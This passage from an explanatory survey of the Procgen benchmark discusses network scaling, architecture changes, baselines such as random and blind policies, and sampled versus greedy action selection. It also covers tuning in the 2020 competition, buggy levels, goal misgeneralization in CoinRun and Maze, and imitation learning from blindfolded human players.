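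According to Cobbe and colleagues, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of *k*, which would make the wider networks about 4 and 16 times as large as the standard one. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) counted 626,256 parameters in the standard network and 1,441,680 in the double-width one, only 2.3 times as many. The increase is smaller because 84% of the standard network's parameters are in a single fully connected layer after the convolutions. Doubling the channels doubles this layer's inputs but not its 256 outputs, so the layer only doubles in size. If the 2019 networks had the same fully connected layer, the widest one was about 5.8 times the standard size.

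Computation grows roughly with the square of the network's width, because convolutions account for nearly all of it. The widest network used about 16 times as much computation per timestep, while all the networks trained for the same number of timesteps. The experiment shows that a wider network learns more from the same amount of play. With a fixed amount of computation, it might be better to train a smaller network for longer.

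### The best size for a given budget

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman examined this trade-off in the easy and hard modes of CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot. They varied the network's size from 1/64 to 8 times the standard parameter count and trained it with a variant of Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a close relative of PPO.

Return is an awkward measure for this purpose because it does not rise smoothly with skill. In StarPilot, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it reaches a return of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and his co-authors therefore converted each return into the least computation with which a network of any size could reach it. They call this quantity intrinsic performance, *I*, and found that it approximately follows a formula:

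```
I^(-β) = (Nc / N)^αN + (Ec / E)^αE
```

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the number of timesteps. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each game and mode. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the agent plays more. Computation, *C*, is roughly proportional to *N* × *E*, so for a fixed *C*, a larger network means fewer timesteps. Setting *E* = *C*/*N* and minimizing the sum gives the best network size, which is proportional to *C* raised to the power αE / (αN + αE).

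When they varied the network's width, this exponent ranged from 0.40 in easy FruitBot to 0.65 in easy StarPilot. With ten times as much compute, the best StarPilot network would be about 4.5 times as large and train for 2.2 times as many timesteps. The best FruitBot network would be 2.5 times as large and train for four times as many. When they varied depth instead, the exponents were between 0.50 and 0.63. They consider the exact values uncertain, partly because they did not tune the learning rate schedule separately for each amount of compute.

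Of the network widths tested, one wider than the standard made the most efficient use of computation only in easy StarPilot. In easy CoinRun, the largest efficient network had a quarter of the standard number of parameters. These results measure how fast agents learn, not how well they perform on held-out levels, where a larger network might still be worth the extra computation.

Widening the network is not enough to make these agents learn as quickly as people. Hilton and his co-authors estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million timesteps to reach a return of 20 in StarPilot. A person playing a slowed-down version reaches that return after a few episodes. Hilton and his co-authors consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because people already know how to recognize objects and the network has to learn this from scratch.

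### Changes to the network's design

The *Impoola* researchers discovered by accident that the final layer was oversized, when a programming mistake shrank it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. Their Impoola network averages each channel over the whole image before this layer, which reduces the double-width network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million. In easy mode, their largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than their largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters.

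Trumpp and colleagues suspect that averaging makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position on the screen. The results fit this idea. Impoola helped most in games where the player moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja on easy difficulty, where the view stays centred on the player, the IMPALA network did better, especially early in training.

Image size also affects generalization. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, drew the games at five sizes from 48 to 112 pixels a side. In easy mode, Impoola's best score on held-out levels was 0.674, at 112 pixels, and IMPALA's was 0.527, at 80 pixels. Both networks had four times the standard number of channels. The scores are averages of the middle half of the normalized returns, so they are not directly comparable with means over all 16 games.

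Most of the agents in that study scored about 0.9 on their training levels, so nearly all the differences between them appeared on new levels. Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, StarPilot, Maze and Heist, so part of the generalization gap in these games may come from the blurry standard image. Raising the resolution from 64 to 112 pixels makes training take about 2.7 times as long.

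In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) used VSOP, a method that explores by adding randomness to the policy network. They first gave the network the last eight images instead of one, with convolutions that also detect patterns over time. Then they doubled the number of images and channels. The mean normalized return on held-out levels in easy mode rose from 0.42 to 0.64, but because they made the last two changes together, the effect of the extra channels is unknown.

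Giving PPO eight images and the new convolutions did not help, and lowered the return in some games. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO collects too little new information to make use of a more powerful network. But their PPO agent had the standard number of channels, so this result does not conflict with the 2019 finding that PPO benefits from wider networks.

### PPO and Rainbow

The last of the 2019 experiments compared PPO with Rainbow, which combines six improvements to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a method known from Atari research. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will lead to and favours the action with the highest estimate. It stores past play and can learn from it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards its data after each update. Cobbe and colleagues trained both on the full distribution of levels with the standard IMPALA network, so this experiment measured only sample efficiency.

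With its usual settings, Rainbow learned almost nothing. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the variety of levels made its updates too noisy, so they averaged the updates from eight parallel workers, which helped greatly. Rainbow then did significantly better than PPO in several games, but PPO was much more consistent across the benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why Rainbow still did badly in some games.

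Rainbow's weaker results may be partly due to its discount factor, which was 0.99, compared with 0.999 for PPO. The lower value could hold an agent back in games with distant goals, so Rainbow might do better with other settings. In the *Impoola* experiments, a DQN agent with several of Rainbow's improvements also did substantially worse than PPO, this time on generalization in easy mode.

Other methods have since outperformed PPO. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares scores after 50 million timesteps. The original PPO baseline has a mean normalized return of 0.41, against 0.65 for PPG and 0.66 for Dreamer, which learns to predict how a game will develop and trains its policy on those predictions. In FruitBot, however, PPO averages 20 and Dreamer averages 11.

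## Judging a reported result

An agent can have a generalization gap of zero because it plays every level well or because it acts at random. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging a method first by its return on held-out levels and using the gap only as a secondary measure. The held-out return also needs something to compare it with.

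### Comparing with random play

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) suggests using the random floor, which is the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels as the agent. Measuring it takes minutes. Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy-mode levels of eight games for 8 million timesteps, with three runs for each of two network designs, and tested the agents on 100 held-out levels. Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million timesteps.

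In the longer Heist runs, the agents did no better than random play on held-out levels, averaging 3.00 against 3.15. They averaged 6.94 on training levels, but the gap of 3.94 between their two scores doesn't show how they compare with random play. Heist gives a reward of 10 for stealing the gem and nothing otherwise, so the agents stole it in 69% of training levels and 30% of held-out ones, while random play managed about 32% of the held-out levels.

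The agents scored 0.15 below the floor, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from -0.73 to 0.44. Training may have helped or hurt a little, but the agents showed no measurable transfer to new levels. Other PPO agents have done no better in this game. The easy-mode baseline in *Local Feature Swapping* averaged 2.7 on held-out levels, and Keshari estimates from a plot that the original 2019 agents ended near 2.

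Comparing generalization gaps is especially misleading when agents play badly. In Heist, one of Keshari's two network designs had a gap 1.06 points smaller than the other's, a statistically clear difference, but both performed near chance on new levels.

Random play had a gap too, averaging 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. A random policy can't overfit, so this difference of 0.39 must come from the choice of levels and luck during play. The number of test episodes therefore matters. If an agent wins 30% of the time in a game that pays 0 or 10, its average return has a standard error of about 0.46 after 100 episodes and 0.14 after 1,000. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty.

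Beating the random floor is still a weak test. This table shows Keshari's held-out returns after 8 million timesteps, next to the returns of the blind policies that define zero on the normalized scale. The two agent columns show the same networks with two ways of choosing actions:

| Game | Random floor | Blind policy | Agent, sampled | Agent, greedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
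| FruitBot | -2.66 | -1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, the agents clearly outscored random play in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive because the two network designs performed so differently. In Dodgeball, the agents scored more than twice as much as random play but less than a policy that cannot see the screen, so it is worth checking a score against both.

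### Sampled and greedy actions

A researcher testing an agent has to decide how it will choose actions from the policy's probabilities. The program can draw each action according to its probability, as PPO does during training (sampled selection), or always take the most probable action (greedy selection).

In Miner, the same networks averaged 5.93 with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones. The chance-level score was 1.17, so a researcher who tested only greedy actions would conclude that the agents played worse than chance. In FruitBot and BossFight, greedy actions usually scored higher, so no fixed correction can convert greedy scores into sampled ones.

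The greedy scores are probably poor partly because the agent gets stuck. If the most probable action has no effect, the next image may be the same as the last, and the agent repeats the action until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that a team in the 2020 Procgen competition had this problem. The team also found ordinary sampling too erratic, so it increased the probability of the most likely actions before sampling, which improved the scores in all games.

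Another possible reason is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three of them move the robot left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 15% and moving up 20%, the total for left is 45%, but greedy selection moves up because 20% is the highest probability of any single action. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The scores did not improve, and those in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor. This makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

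Duplicate actions also inflate entropy, a common measure of how undecided a policy is. Depending on the game, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from actions with identical effects. High entropy in a training log is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent has failed to learn.

Papers often don't mention how their agents chose actions, but their code usually samples them. Keshari examined twelve public codebases, eleven of which test agents on held-out levels. All eleven sample the actions of PPO and similar agents, nine of them without setting this explicitly where the test runs. Six, including OpenAI's original training code, report a running average of test episodes played during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari did not measure how much this affects the scores and does not claim that any published result is wrong.

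The study covers only half of the games, all in easy mode, and its agents were weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million timesteps. The standard setup rescales rewards during training, but Keshari did not, and used only 16 copies of each game at a time. The choice between sampled and greedy actions probably matters less for stronger agents, whose policies tend to put more probability on one action. In Heist, though, greedy selection still scored only 0.92 on held-out levels after 25 million timesteps. Those longer runs used 256 copies of the game instead of 16, so their results don't isolate the effect of longer training.

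### Tuning the baseline

A new method can look good because the PPO agent it is compared with is poorly tuned. The 2020 competition gives an idea of how much the standard PPO agent could be improved. Entrants submitted training code, and the organizers ran it on the 16 public games and four secret ones. They limited training to 8 million timesteps and two hours on one GPU. Mohanty and colleagues describe two tracks, one with 200 training levels per game and one with unlimited levels. In both, the organizers tested the agents on 1,000 randomly chosen levels per game.

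| Entry | Method | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| TRI (winner) | PPG | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The scores are mean normalized returns over all 20 games. The baseline followed the 2019 implementation. TRI won both tracks with PPG, a PPO-related algorithm that Hilton and colleagues later used in their scaling study. The team also randomly shifted the training images and penalized the agent for doing nothing.

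MSRL kept the PPO algorithm unchanged and scored more than two and a half times as high as the baseline with 200 levels. The team tuned all of PPO's settings, including lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and lambda from 0.95 to 0.8. It also added L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights in the network. But it used a larger network too, so tuning and regularization don't account for the whole improvement.

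The entrant ttom got the biggest improvement from changing the network, by doubling the number of channels and averaging the output of the last convolutional layer before the fully connected layer. *Impoola* studied a similar form of averaging five years later.

These results make it hard to generalize the 2019 gaps beyond the particular network, settings and amount of training used with PPO. But the competition did not show that tuning removes overfitting, because its scores are held-out returns and don't measure the generalization gap. Limiting training to 200 levels lowered the score by almost the same amount for the baseline (0.17) and MSRL (0.14), although teams could enter different code in the two tracks. It seems that tuning made the agents much better overall but the number of training levels still mattered.

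The settings that work best for 8 million timesteps may also work poorly for the 200 million of a standard hard-mode run. The competition counted only the best of three trials. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so competition scores are not directly comparable with averages over several runs.

A recent example shows why the baseline matters. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) modified PPO to penalize policies whose outputs change in complicated ways as one image blends into another. They trained on 500 hard-mode levels of Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot, with three runs each. The penalty raised final returns on unseen levels in three of the games and sped up learning in Jumper.

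This is good evidence that the penalty improves Zhang and colleagues' PPO agent in these four games. But they tuned the strength of the penalty, so a fair test would tune ordinary PPO about as much, perhaps including the L2 regularization that worked so well for MSRL. Their discussion of the results also doesn't include a random policy's score as a floor or specify how the agents chose actions. A floor would be most useful in Dodgeball, where PPO agents often score close to a blind policy.

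### Faulty levels

In Jumper, a bug ends about 7% of levels after one action, so Cobbe and colleagues' belief that more than 99% of levels are solvable in every game can't be right. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies immediately, which is compatible with the 99% figure. OpenAI also lists rare Miner levels in which a diamond or the exit is unreachable. In BigFish, the player can get trapped at the edge of the screen.

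OpenAI's choice to leave these faults in place is reasonable for comparing methods, because every method faces the same ones. The faults matter more when someone reads a score as a measure of skill. For example, a normalized return of 0.9 in hard-mode Jumper is almost at the ceiling of 0.92.

The faults can also create a small gap. A random set of 200 Jumper levels contains about 14 faulty ones on average, but could easily contain 7 or 21. Seven more or fewer faulty levels would change the best possible average return by about 0.35 points. Researchers who use the standard seeds all get the same faulty levels, so this variation matters mainly when they compare results from different training sets.

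Very short episodes can distort a test in another way. If a program runs 64 copies of Jumper and stops after the first 100 finished episodes, it will count too many levels that end immediately. Counting the same number of episodes from each copy, as Keshari did, avoids this.

### What held-out levels cannot test

An agent can rely on a feature shared by all of a generator's levels and still get a perfect score on held-out levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right earns the same return as one that has learned to look for coins.

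To tell these apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained PPO on 100,000 hard-mode levels for 200 million timesteps and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. More training levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin is in the same place in all of them.

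The agent might instead have learned to run to the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that predicts reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure and found that agents could handle coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. The problem was harder to fix in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agents later ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.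 Placing the cheese within a larger region during training helped, but agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

Even when the coin has been moved, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin is often in an agent's path, so the agent can collect it without looking for it. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

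Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks like Procgen for giving researchers control over little more than the seed. A researcher can choose how many levels to train on, but can't easily request levels with more enemies than before or familiar obstacles in a new combination. The benchmark therefore measures generalization as a whole, and researchers can't tell from a low score which kind of change caused it. Kirk and colleagues prefer environments that generate some features at random and let the researcher set others. Researchers can run such experiments in Procgen, as they did with the moved coin, but they have to modify the game's source code first.

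### Searching and planning in Maze and Heist

Maze and Heist are the games in which PPO's held-out returns stay closest to chance. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues made progress on both in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human play. People played 200 easy-mode levels of each game, 20 times per level. Some saw the whole screen, while others saw only the area around their character. The networks trained on the full images in both cases, so the training data differed only in how people played.

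Both kinds of network came close to the maximum score on the training levels. The network that copied the fully sighted players overfitted, and its score on new levels fell slightly as training continued. The one that copied the "blindfolded" players kept improving on new levels and ended with a clearly higher score.

A person who sees the whole maze usually takes the shortest route, which is useful only in that maze, while someone who sees only a small part has to search, and the same way of searching works in other mazes. The blindfolded players averaged 51.6 timesteps per maze, compared with 28.6 for sighted players, so their recordings also contained more data. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained another network on enough sighted play to match the total number of timesteps, and it still overfitted.

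They also derived a limit on how far the copied policy can fall short of the best one. One term is proportional to the square root of *I*/*m*, where *I* is the amount of information about the particular level that goes into the player's decisions and *m* is the number of levels played. Halving *I* reduces this term as much as doubling the number of levels. The limit also grows with the player's own mistakes, so a blindfold that makes the game too hard can raise the limit overall.

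The results suggest that 200 levels are enough to learn something useful about new mazes, and that PPO's failure is not simply due to a lack of levels. They can't be compared directly with PPO's results, because the networks learned from people and had a memory of earlier images. They also chose among only four actions in Maze and eight in Heist, instead of the usual 15. Random play probably finds the goal more often when there are fewer useless actions, so these agents need a random baseline that uses the same reduced set of actions.

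A high return in Maze doesn't mean that an agent can plan a route. The mouse gets the same reward for reaching the cheese in time whether it goes straight there or searches most of the maze first. To tell which the agent has learned to do, a researcher would have to report how many timesteps it took and compare that with the shortest route.
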